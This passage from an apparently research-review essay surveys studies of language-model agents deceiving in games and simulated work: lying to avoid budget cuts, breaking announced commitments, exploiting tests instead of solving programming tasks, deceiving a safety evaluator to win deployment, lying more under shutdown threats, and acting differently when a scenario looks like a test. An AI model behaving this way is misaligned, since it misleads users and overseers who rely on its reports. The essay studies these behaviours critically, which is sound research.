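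The two columns may differ because each extra dollar is worth less to a group that already has more. If the value of a budget is proportional to its logarithm, a cut from $3 million to $2 million matters exactly as much as an increase from $3 million to $4.5 million, because both change the budget by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5 lied 28 per cent of the time to avoid the cut and 12 per cent of the time to get the increase. With 50 responses in each case, this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence against the explanation.

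In the most direct test, the group would end up with $4 million if the model lied and $3 million if it told the truth, and only the starting budget varied. GPT-5 lied 26 per cent of the time when the group already had $4 million, but only 2 per cent of the time when it had $3 million. People are also often more sensitive to losses than to equal gains (loss aversion), and the model could have picked up this pattern from human writing. It may instead have learned that lying to protect something is more acceptable than lying to get ahead, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

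The experiment used one scenario and one goal, and another language model graded the responses, with people checking only some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.0 lied more often overall and showed the same difference between losses and gains, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 showed no such difference. Sonnet 4.6 often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its honesty may not carry over to real work.

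Larger studies disagree about whether threats or rewards produce more deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models software tasks with impossible requirements and measured how often a model recognised the problem but still presented the task as achievable. The rate was 49.88 per cent with no added incentive, 55.60 when the user promised a reward, and 68.45 when the user applied pressure, for example by describing the consequences of failure.

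By contrast, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecepEval* that possible gains led to more deception than pressure did in most of the nine models they tested. The agents had to report what a software tool had done, and one might, for instance, claim to have downloaded a file that the tool had reported missing. Unlike the budget experiment, neither study matched the size of the threat to the size of the reward, and pressure in these studies could include a deadline or a strict instruction as well as a loss. They therefore don't settle whether models are averse to losses in particular.

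A stated loss can also have almost no effect on deception. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models never deceived in a game with no threat. Telling them what would count as losing raised the deception rate to 1.28 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 per cent in Qwen3-235B, and left GPT-4o at zero. Threatening to shut the model down had a much larger effect on some models, but none on GPT-4o.

Money has a more consistent effect on the advice that models give. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time, and an honest answer tended to become less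 likely as the potential loss grew. However, the models were advising somebody else, so their answers may not predict what they would do themselves.

Adding incentives to deceive can make a model deceive less. Xu and colleagues started with tasks that offered Claude Opus 5 a possible gain, then added pressure, conflicting goals and an easy opportunity to deceive. Its deception rate fell from 58.7 to 19.3 per cent, while its explicit refusal rate rose from 24.2 to 57.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the combined incentives made the invitation to deceive more obvious. Raising the stakes in an experiment may therefore also make a model more likely to detect that it is being invited to deceive.

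### Honest in one design, faithless in another

The clearest similarity between models and people is that both pass on less information as their interests diverge from the receiver's. But the largest bias in the advice game was only 12 per cent of the scale, well below the 25 per cent at which the theory predicts babbling. Cai and Wang tested people at a bias equal to half the scale, and how models behave in such a sharp conflict is unknown.

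The effect of payoff size is harder to compare between people and models. People lie more for a larger prize in sender-receiver games, but prize size has little effect on their private reports of a die roll. Similarly, GPT-5 lied more as the sum grew in the budget experiment, but it broke its promise for any profit at all in the public goods game. A likely explanation is that it had no strong reason to keep its word in the public goods game, whereas reporting a false performance score is recognisably fraudulent, so the model may need a larger incentive to do it.

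The studies also measure deception differently. Measuring how much information messages carry can make a misleading model look honest. An advisor that always adds 0.12 to the truth scores well because a receiver can work out the true state, but a study that counted false statements would record a lie in nearly every message. The promise games can make a helpful model look dishonest, because they count an agent as lying even if it breaks its word to save the lake for everyone.

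A model's willingness to lie also depends on whom the lie would hurt and how. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents for companies that wanted to withhold something customers were owed, such as a refund. Each model first had to identify what the customer was owed, to rule out ignorance. It then received a private business goal that favoured the company, with no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 told no lies in the scored conversations, although it had exaggerated to the receiver in the advice game. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of them, for example by inventing a company policy. Every model faced the same conflict of interest, so this variation must come from the models themselves.

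A model that rarely lies to customers may still deceive in other work. Claude Sonnet 5 lied in fewer than 2 per cent of the customer-service conversations. In Xu and colleagues' programming tasks, where deception included exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem, its deception rate was 22 per cent without an added incentive and 68 per cent with one.

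## Does repeated play make language-model agents more honest?

In a one-round promise game, an agent never again meets the players it has let down. Repeated play gives it a reason to keep its word, as long as the others remember what it did and it will need their trust later. In many games, language models break fewer promises as the rounds go on. In some of those games, though, this is only because they stop promising to cooperate, and they cooperate no more than before.

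### Ten rounds of promises

For *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had five agents play the same game together for ten rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, stating what it intends to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses an action.
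4. Each agent learns what everyone did and earned, then gives every other player a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short comment. These notes appear in its next planning prompt.

The table shows how often agents broke their announced commitments when all five agents in a group ran the same model. Each figure covers 1,000 decisions, from 20 groups over ten rounds. In the El Farol bar game, a player who goes to the bar earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise. Staying at home earns 0.

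| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Every model was fairly reliable in at least one game and unreliable in another, so a single average would describe none of them well.

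Many of the broken commitments appeared in the private plans. In the diner's dilemma, nearly every time GPT-5.2 broke its word, it had written beforehand that it would announce one meal and order the other. These plans are weaker evidence of intention than they look, because the model wrote them on request. The prompt also had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

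### How the rates changed

Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game, the rate of broken commitments fell from 70 per cent in the first round to 50 in the second and 44 in the tenth. It fell by more than ten points in ten combinations, rose by more than ten in one, and hardly moved in the other seven. Shi and colleagues describe four patterns:

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
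|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Steady | Llama, El Farol bar | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Rapid fall | Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Rapid fall | Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Rapid fall | GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Gradual fall | Claude, fishing | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Gradual fall | Llama, weakest link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
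| Rise | GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Claude's deception rate in the diner's dilemma fell from 100 to 6 per cent because the agents became honest about not cooperating, while their orders hardly changed. Each diner earns 2 if all five order the expensive meal and 3 if all five order the cheap one. The Claude agents earned almost exactly 2 in every round, so they must nearly always have ordered the expensive meal. In the first round they all announced the cheap meal, but from the second round they mostly announced the expensive one.

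In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both went from breaking almost every promise to keeping almost every promise, but only Claude also became more cooperative. The pool grows by half, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's average payoff in the last round was 5.03, which means its agents contributed almost nothing and said so. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means its average contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 of the 5 tokens.

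The one clear rise, GPT-5.2's in the volunteer's dilemma, is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues think that the model learned to leave volunteering to others. If so, the strategy worked poorly, because the model's average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. The second figure implies that nobody volunteered in seven or eight of the 20 groups, compared with at most three in the first round. Only 4.5 per cent of these broken commitments matched a private plan to deceive. More likely, an agent honestly announced that it would volunteer, saw others announce the same, and decided that it wasn't needed, which left no volunteers when all five agents reasoned this way.

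### Lies that earn nothing

Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about equally often in the diner's dilemma, but Llama agents averaged a payoff of 2.99 and GPT-5.2 agents 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which helped the other diners, and because all five did it, they all did well. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. A single diner who does this to four honest companions earns 6.80 and leaves them with 1.80 each. When all five do it, there is no honest diner to exploit, and the group earns the same as it would have with no announcements.

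In the El Farol game, the Llama agents' lies did no harm but brought them no benefit either. The agents announced that they were going to the bar, then stayed at home and earned an average payoff of 0.01. Two of them could have gone and earned 10 each.

The trust scores don't distinguish these cases. Llama agents in the diner's dilemma rated each other 1.07 out of 5 on average, slightly lower than the 1.17 among GPT-5.2 agents, even though Llama's broken promises saved everyone money. The prompt defined a 5 as "reliably follows through", so the scores measured consistency more than goodwill.

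### Protecting a reputation or giving up a useless lie?

An agent must expect further rounds to care about its reputation, and the prompts in *When Agents Lie* gave it little reason to expect any. The first planning prompt described a single game and did not mention repetition, and no prompt gave the number of rounds. An agent could discover that play continued only by being asked to score the others and then finding its notes when it made a new plan. The first-round rates are therefore, in effect, one-shot rates. The agents also did not know which round was the last, so they could not plan to cheat in it, and the average rate was slightly lower in the tenth round than in the ninth.

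Only the notes carried over between rounds. An agent planning its second round could read that each of the others had announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, but it did not get a list of its own past payoffs. Four such notes were enough to show Claude that announcing a cheap meal does not get anyone else to order one. If the others will order the expensive meal whatever Claude announces, it gains nothing from lying or from a reputation for honesty, so its fall to 6 per cent looks like the result of giving up a lie that didn't work.

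Claude's behaviour in the public goods game fits reputation-building better, because contributions rose as trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19. But agents that simply gave more when others gave more would produce the same pattern. The notes could also have encouraged honesty directly, since they included a reliability grade for every player.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a falling reputation is enough to make a model honest. Four models played merchants who wrote product listings over six rounds and could invent attractive features. In some runs, invented features led to complaints, which lowered the merchant's star rating and, in turn, its sales. In the others, the rating stayed high whatever the merchant wrote.

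The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants invented. They invented less only when a drop in the rating also triggered a note to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have hurt them. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The merchants went back to inventing features if the note disappeared as soon as the rating recovered.

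A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect, so the content of the note mattered. However, every merchant that received the specific note also suffered the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the lost sales contributed. At the least, these models did not connect a falling rating with their own inventions unless something in the prompt pointed to the link.

### Mixed groups

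Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents of one model into a group that otherwise ran another. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent did badly:

| Llama's companions | Llama announces | Llama's payoff | Companions' payoff | Llama's cheap meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-5.2 agents | First | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% |
| Four GPT-5.2 agents | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% |
| Four Claude agents | First | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% |
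| Four Claude agents | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% |

The last column follows from the payoffs, because each cheap meal adds 1 to the group's total but leaves whoever orders it 5 behind anyone who orders the expensive meal. Whenever Llama ordered a cheap meal, it paid for its companions' expensive ones, and this loss persisted over all ten rounds.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama takes an announced cheap meal as a commitment and responds in kind, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as non-binding. The rise from 31 to 58 per cent when Llama heard all four GPT-5.2 agents' announcements before making its own supports this account. The results from the all-Llama groups don't support it, because each agent heard the others announce the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one anyway.

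Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. In groups with a single outsider, nearly every agent ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00. But how often an agent lied depended heavily on which model was in the majority. A lone GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents broke 21 to 27 per cent of its commitments, compared with 97 per cent among other GPT-5.2 agents. Being more honest did not increase its earnings, so it was probably adapting to what the other agents announced.

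An agent can earn more than the others without exploiting them. The largest payoff gap in the study came from the El Farol game, where a lone Claude agent that announced last earned 8.51 more than the four Llama agents. It took nothing from them, because they stayed at home and would have earned about 0 without it.

The results for pairs of outsiders are hard to interpret, and the paper may have swapped some labels for these groups. In the diner's dilemma, two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents came out 2.85 ahead, whereas a single Llama agent came out behind. In the El Farol game, GPT-5.2 agents placed among Llama agents broke about 43 per cent of their commitments when there was one outsider and 93 per cent when there were two, while Llama's rate fell from 98 to 43 per cent.

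The results of an informal tournament, described by a hobbyist on an online forum in January 2026, are consistent with those from the mixed groups. The models played So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which a player has to betray an ally to win. Against weaker models, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. Against three copies of itself, it never proposed the bank and instead arranged to take turns. These are one person's counts, and at least one model seems to have lost track of who held which chips, so the results are more a reason to run a proper experiment than evidence.

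### Memory that changes the kind of lie

In *When Agents Lie*, each agent relied on its own impressions of the others. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents in some runs a factual record of how truthful their neighbours had been so far. Twenty agents running GPT-5-mini each controlled industry and an army for up to 40 turns and shared a natural environment that they could exhaust. Every turn, each agent told its neighbours whom it would attack next, if anyone, and the researchers counted a lie whenever its next action did not match.

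Agents lied in 44 per cent of declarations when the prompt did not mention lying and in 65 per cent when it permitted lying. The record left the overall rate largely unchanged. It reduced the most harmful lie, promising peace and then attacking, but this made up no more than about 2 per cent of declarations under any condition. In most lies, the agent did not carry out a threat, or it attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. An agent may also have changed its plan between turns, especially if its army had shrunk.

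The record seems to have helped the agents more as listeners than as speakers. When lying was not explicitly permitted, they preserved 54 per cent of the environment with the record and 40 per cent without it, although they fought about as much in both cases.

Memory can also make it more rewarding to gain trust and then exploit it. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon, in which a secret minority tries to sabotage a team's missions. In most of the games, the agents remembered earlier ones. Saboteurs let early missions succeed to gain trust before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or large reasoning budget, compared with 27 of 76 comparison games with a small budget. Human senders used the same strategy in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment. Avalon's rules assign the saboteurs a deceptive role, so the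 result concerns how models deceive, not whether they choose to.

The agents also chose players with good reputations for more missions. In one series of 50 games, the two players the others had praised most got 46 per cent more places than the two they had praised least. The game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's past loyalty did not show which side they were on now. Some agents noticed this and warned the others.

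### Long projects under one supervisor

Working relationships last longer and are messier than most of these games. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each of 11 models carry out 14 linked consulting tasks for the same supervisor, played by another language model. The supervisor gave feedback and kept a running trust score, while random events such as missing data or an investor's deadline added pressure. A third model then read the whole history and flagged deception. The lowest rate was 21 per cent of interactions, for Claude Sonnet 4, and the highest was 79 per cent, for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

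Models that deceived more had lower trust scores, but trust did not restrain them much. Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and ends up fabricating information unless the supervisor corrects it. After repeated reminders to cite its sources in a certain way, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had absorbed the requirement but kept citing them incorrectly. Trust may have had little effect because low scores had few consequences, since task completion depended on the supervisor's satisfaction with the work rather than on the trust score.

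This simulation can't show whether a long relationship makes models more or less deceptive, because it has no version with the same tasks under a new supervisor each time. It does show that the length of the record affects what an observer can detect. The auditor found 7.1 per cent more deception when it had the whole history than when it judged each step separately.

A count of false messages may miss deception altogether if agents can stay silent. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) compared the one-shot and repeated promise games with a resource-gathering simulation in which agents did not have to announce anything. In the simulation, the agents' planned deception consisted of withholding information. The ten-round games required an announcement every round, so an agent could protect its record only by being honest or vague, and the format allowed little vagueness.

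### The same partner, or just another round?

Meeting the same partner again has only a modest effect on people's honesty. In Wilson and Vespa's investment game, the difference in honesty between senders with fixed and changing partners could have been due to chance. Honesty changes much more among language models, but these changes are measured between early and late rounds in the same group, so they combine the effect of a continuing relationship with that of everything the agents learned about the game.

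*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the two. Six models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others' cooperation. They played each game once, repeatedly with the same partners, or repeatedly with random new partners whose recent history they could see. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everybody does, the models averaged 0.07 in single games, 0.59 with fixed partners and 0.32 with changing ones. The average with changing partners was 0.23 when the models could also see the history of their partners' earlier partners.

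Fixed partners therefore matter a great deal for cooperation between models, and a visible record was a poor substitute. Models cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people gave more under indirect reciprocity, where generosity is repaid by someone other than the recipient. Varying the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent made no difference to cooperation with fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. This counts less heavily against the models because, in theory, any chance above 50 per cent is enough to sustain cooperation in this version of the game.

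The players in *CoopEval* made no announcements, so its results can't show whether fixed partners make models more honest. Claude's honest admission that it would order the expensive meal would count as a failure to cooperate.

The missing control is a version of the ten-round promise game that replaces all four of the agent's companions after every round. The new companions would know nothing about the agent's past, but the agent would keep its notes on earlier rounds, so it could learn as much about the game as an agent with fixed companions. Experimenters would have to tell the agents in both versions at the start that play would continue, and with whom. If Claude's false announcements in the diner's dilemma fell just as steeply with new companions as with fixed ones, concern for its reputation could not be the reason. If its contributions in the public goods game rose only with fixed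 companions, the increase would be due to the continuing relationship.

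## Are language models responding to incentives or to cues in the prompt?

When a language model deceives in a game with stated payoffs, it may have worked out that deception earns a higher payoff, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of story and continued it in the usual way. Its training text contains many crooked salesmen, bluffing poker players and corporate cover-ups, so a prompt about a used-car dealer could produce a dishonest sales pitch whatever the payoffs are. If the model is following cues like these, a payoff affects it only as another cue. A large sum of money might increase deception just because it makes the story sound like one in which somebody cheats.

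Researchers can try to tell the two explanations apart by changing the story and keeping the payoffs, or the other way round:

| Change to the prompt | Prediction if the model follows incentives | Prediction if it follows cues |
|---|---|---|
| New story, same payoffs | No change | Behaviour changes with the story |
| New payoffs, same story | More deception where it pays more | Little change, unless the numbers are themselves a cue |
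| Every payoff multiplied by the same positive number | No change, because the same actions still pay best | Possible change, if large or small numbers suggest a different situation |

Neither kind of test fully separates incentives from cues. Changing the story can change what a player has reason to expect, since friends have a relationship to protect even if the payoff table leaves it out. Changing a payoff also slightly changes the wording of the prompt.

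### The same payoffs in a different story

In a 2024 experiment, Lorè and Heydari had three models play four games under several stories, including a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, estimated the cooperation rates from the published charts. These are the figures for GPT-4, with 300 runs behind each:

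| Game | When cooperating pays better | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Never | 0% | 99% |
| Snowdrift, or chicken | Only if the other player defects | 0% | 99% |
| Stag hunt | Only if the other player cooperates | 82% | 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | Always | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the story took GPT-4 from never cooperating to almost always cooperating, as cue-following predicts. But the payoffs also mattered in the business-meeting story, where cooperation rose from 0 to 100 per cent for GPT-4 and from 3 to 86 per cent for LLaMa-2 across games that made cooperation increasingly rewarding. In the story about friends, both models cooperated at least 91 per cent of the time in every game. The story seems to have determined how much the payoffs affected cooperation.

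These models are old, and people are sensitive to the story too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested a community or a market.

A story doesn't always have such a large effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to free-ride. However, the retold version had only one run, and the original had five. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gave models the same payoffs and history either as a plain game or as a chief executive's financial decisions. The main findings about how well the models inferred an opponent's strategy did not change. A story may therefore change a model's choices without changing its predictions about the other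 player's actions.

Payoff tables can act as cues too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit numbers to a realistic scenario made models more self-interested. When the prompts for 490 prisoner's dilemmas gave only the payoffs and no story, the vast majority of models defected. The numbers may have made the incentives clearer, or made the prompt look like a game theory exercise, where the textbook answer is to defect.

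### The same game with bigger numbers

*More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested the last prediction in the first table by multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by a constant. It also varied the language of the prompt. The players could not send messages, so the experiment measured cooperation and inferred strategy, not deception.

In the expanded version, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves. The payoffs were penalties, which players should keep low. Two cooperators received 2 each and two defectors 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the other 10. Huynh and colleagues multiplied these amounts by ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the games in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. They also told each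 player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the supposedly cooperative players cooperated:

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Effect of "cooperative" at the two smallest scales | Effect at the eight larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −14 | +2 |
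| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% and 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's behaviour changed with the scale of the penalties, although the best action stayed the same. The direction of the change varied between models. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. In an earlier set of games with three older models and three scales, larger stakes generally seemed to increase cooperation.

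A player who chooses more carefully when more is at stake would also respond to scale, so these changes alone don't rule out incentive-following. The effect of the personas is harder to reconcile with incentive-following, because at the smallest scales all five models cooperated less when told that they were cooperative.

Some of the models may have misread the penalties as rewards, which would swap the roles of cooperation and defection. Two players who both chose what Huynh and colleagues count as defection would then earn 6 each, while two who both chose cooperation would earn only 2 each. A player who chose cooperation when their partner chose defection would earn 10. A selfish model that made this mistake would pick what the researchers count as cooperation, which would explain why "selfish" raised the measured cooperation rate of Qwen and Grok at every scale. The Arabic and Chinese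 prompts encouraged the mistake by listing penalties and then asking the player to maximise a reward, but Qwen's reversal is too large to come from only two of the five languages. The experiment did not test whether the models understood the payoffs.

Huynh and colleagues suggest other causes, such as the unfamiliarity of payoffs below 1 and differences in how companies train their models. In a small check with Gemini, writing the same penalties with an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about one percentage point. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about ten points, so number formatting alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

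The response to scale also varied by language, and four of the five models showed their largest swings in English. Because of the faulty wording in Arabic and Chinese, these differences may not be due to language itself.

The researchers inferred strategies by comparing each player's ten moves with four standard rules, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. Most games fitted none of the rules exactly. About 95 per cent of the "copy the partner" labels were a classifier's best guess about moves that matched no rule exactly. The labels therefore describe what the play resembled and are weak evidence of what a model intended.

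### One hidden-role game in ten settings

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying deception. Five players, each a different model, go on three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors. Defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without being caught, so they have to mislead the others in the discussions between moves.

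The rules are the same in ten themes, from a fantasy quest to an insurance company that can deny valid claims. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, including at least 30 games for each model in each theme. The table shows how often some of the models chose to cooperate:

| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Policing | Criminal | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 95% |
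| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 87% | 71% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 80% | 97% | 82% | 29% | 76% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 100% | 12% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 20% |

Gemma always cooperated as an insurer and usually defected as a police officer, a difference the payoffs can't explain. Gemini defected most of the time in every theme, so the theme made little difference to its behaviour.

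A model's response to the theme can also reflect something like a preference about outcomes. In the criminal theme, cooperating is the immoral choice because it means helping to carry out a crime, and Claude and Llama both cooperated less there than in the insurance theme. A person who refused to deny sick people's claims for a few points would still be considering incentives, but weighing them against something else. Such a preference doesn't easily explain why Gemma defected in the policing theme, where defecting means abusing authority for personal gain.

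Olson and colleagues also changed the rewards for eight of the models. Multiplying every reward by ten had little effect on most of them, but multiplying only the reward linked to catching a defector changed some models' choice of role much more. This would be expected if the models were following incentives, since only the second change affects how the payoffs of the two roles compare. The same models can be sensitive to both the theme and the relative payoffs.

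Games that assign roles can't show whether a model deceives because of incentives or because of cues in the prompt. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), agents running Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the crew. The impostors deceived mainly through vague statements and rarely lied outright. Their role called for deception and their payoff rewarded it, so both explanations predict the deception.

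### With and without an instruction to scheme

A direct instruction is the strongest cue a prompt can contain. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, compared how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B behaved with and without one.

In the first game, the model played Maya, a blogger who advises a tourist on where to eat. One restaurant serves the authentic local food the tourist wants, but the other pays Maya a 20 per cent commission. In the scheming version, Pham instructed the model to steer the tourist towards the second restaurant and to lie if necessary. Most models succeeded nearly every time. In the basic version, Pham asked the model only to balance Maya's business needs with her reputation and the client's satisfaction. When the tourist trusted Maya fully and both remembered earlier consultations, three of the four models still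 recommended the commission-paying restaurant in most trials, including Claude in 85 per cent. With a less trusting tourist, the three models other than Claude recommended it in half of the trials or fewer.

The models therefore didn't need to be told to mislead the tourist. But the basic prompt also described Maya as a blogger criticised for recommending only her sponsors, so a model could have been playing a familiar character. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the scheming version changed the incentive as well, measuring Maya's success by whether the tourist booked the paying restaurant.

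In the second game, one model evaluated whether another was safe to deploy. Pham told the model being evaluated that it was misaligned and could confess or deceive. Confessing earned 5 points if the evaluator approved the model and 0 otherwise. Deceiving earned 15 points if it worked and lost 10 if it failed. All four models deceived every time, whether or not they were told to.

If the evaluator approves every confession, deception pays better when its chance of success, q, satisfies:

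15q − 10(1 − q) > 5, or q > 0.6

Three of the models succeeded every time, so deception was the better way to earn points. But the prompt described the system as a skilled liar that put its own deployment above human welfare. A model that ignored the points and acted out this description would have deceived just as often. Reversing the rewards while keeping the description would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

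Threats to shut a model down raise the same difficulty. In *Lying to Win*, such a threat increased deception from zero to 27 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent in Qwen3-235B. The threat raised the stakes, but it also resembled a familiar science fiction plot, so the increase could be a response to either.

Cues don't always work, either. An appeal for honesty had almost no effect on the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' advice game.

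### What a model's explanations can show

Researchers often ask a model to write down its plan. A plan to mislead looks like direct evidence of intention, and it helps rule out some innocent explanations. If Maya's private notes identify the better restaurant and describe how to steer the tourist away from it, the recommendation was probably not a mistake.

But asking for a plan can shape the plan. Pham asked the system being evaluated which strategy it would pursue, "confess vs deceive", and how it would maximise its points. A model that writes a deceptive plan may just be continuing the scenario in the prompt, and its later messages may follow the plan because the plan is now part of the text. The plan can therefore influence the deception without revealing a prior motive. The absence of a plan is also weak evidence of honesty, because a model need not write down everything that affects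 its answer.

Models' explanations afterwards are even less reliable. Pham asked the models that had received the scheming instruction, which told them to deceive, whether they had tried to mislead the tourist. GPT-4o always said yes and Claude always said no. Llama said yes every time in one version of the game, but only a quarter of the time in another.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to check a model's explanations of its own choices. The model plays a guessing game about a secret choice among ten options, and its answers to two questions leave only one option possible. Each version of the prompt changes a single clause, for example to state the secret choice or attribute it to another player. The researchers then ask, "Why did you choose that option?" If a model gives an equally confident reason when the choice was somebody else's, its reasons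 are poor evidence of how it makes its own choices.

A better test of intention, based on Ward and colleagues' definition, guarantees the outcome in advance. Researchers could tell Maya that the tourist had already booked the paying restaurant and see whether she still praised it. This test requires no account of her motives, but the model must understand the new situation.

### Models that suspect a test

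A model may also respond to signs that the scenario in the prompt is not real. Olson and colleagues worry about what game designers call the magic circle, a setting where the rules of the game replace ordinary social obligations. A model that recognises a game may deceive more freely than it would at work, while one that recognises a safety test might deceive less, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 perhaps did in the budget experiment.

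The LieCraft results give mixed support to the magic circle explanation. Qwen2.5 cooperated in 12 per cent of choices in the fantasy theme, the most game-like of the ten, and in at least 71 per cent in every other theme. But Gemma3-27B and Llama 3.3 cooperated more in the fantasy theme than they did on average. Olson and colleagues did not measure whether the models thought they were playing a game, so Qwen's behaviour could have another cause.

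To learn whether a model is responding to incentives or to cues in the prompt, researchers could randomly add or remove signs of a test while keeping the payoffs and the rest of the story the same. This would be more informative than comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison wouldn't settle the question, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the runs that look most artificial may also contain the strongest temptation to deceive.

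### Predictions that don't depend on the cause

For many purposes, the cause may not matter. If an AI adviser recommends worse products whenever it earns a commission, its clients need to know, whether the adviser is calculating its gain or imitating dishonest advisers. In the budget experiment, GPT-5 made false reports more often as the threatened cut grew. A company could use that result to decide which reports to check without knowing the cause.

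Whether a model responds to incentives or to cues affects how far a prediction extends, because a pattern that depends on a cue may disappear when the wording changes. Gemma3-27B never defected as an insurer but defected nearly nine times in ten as a police officer, so testing it in only one role would have given a misleading prediction for the other. A test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in either theme would have predicted its behaviour in the other quite well. Under the same rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 95 per cent of its choices across the ten themes and Gemini in only 20 per cent, so a forecast has to account for the model as well as the incentive.

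### An experiment to separate the explanations

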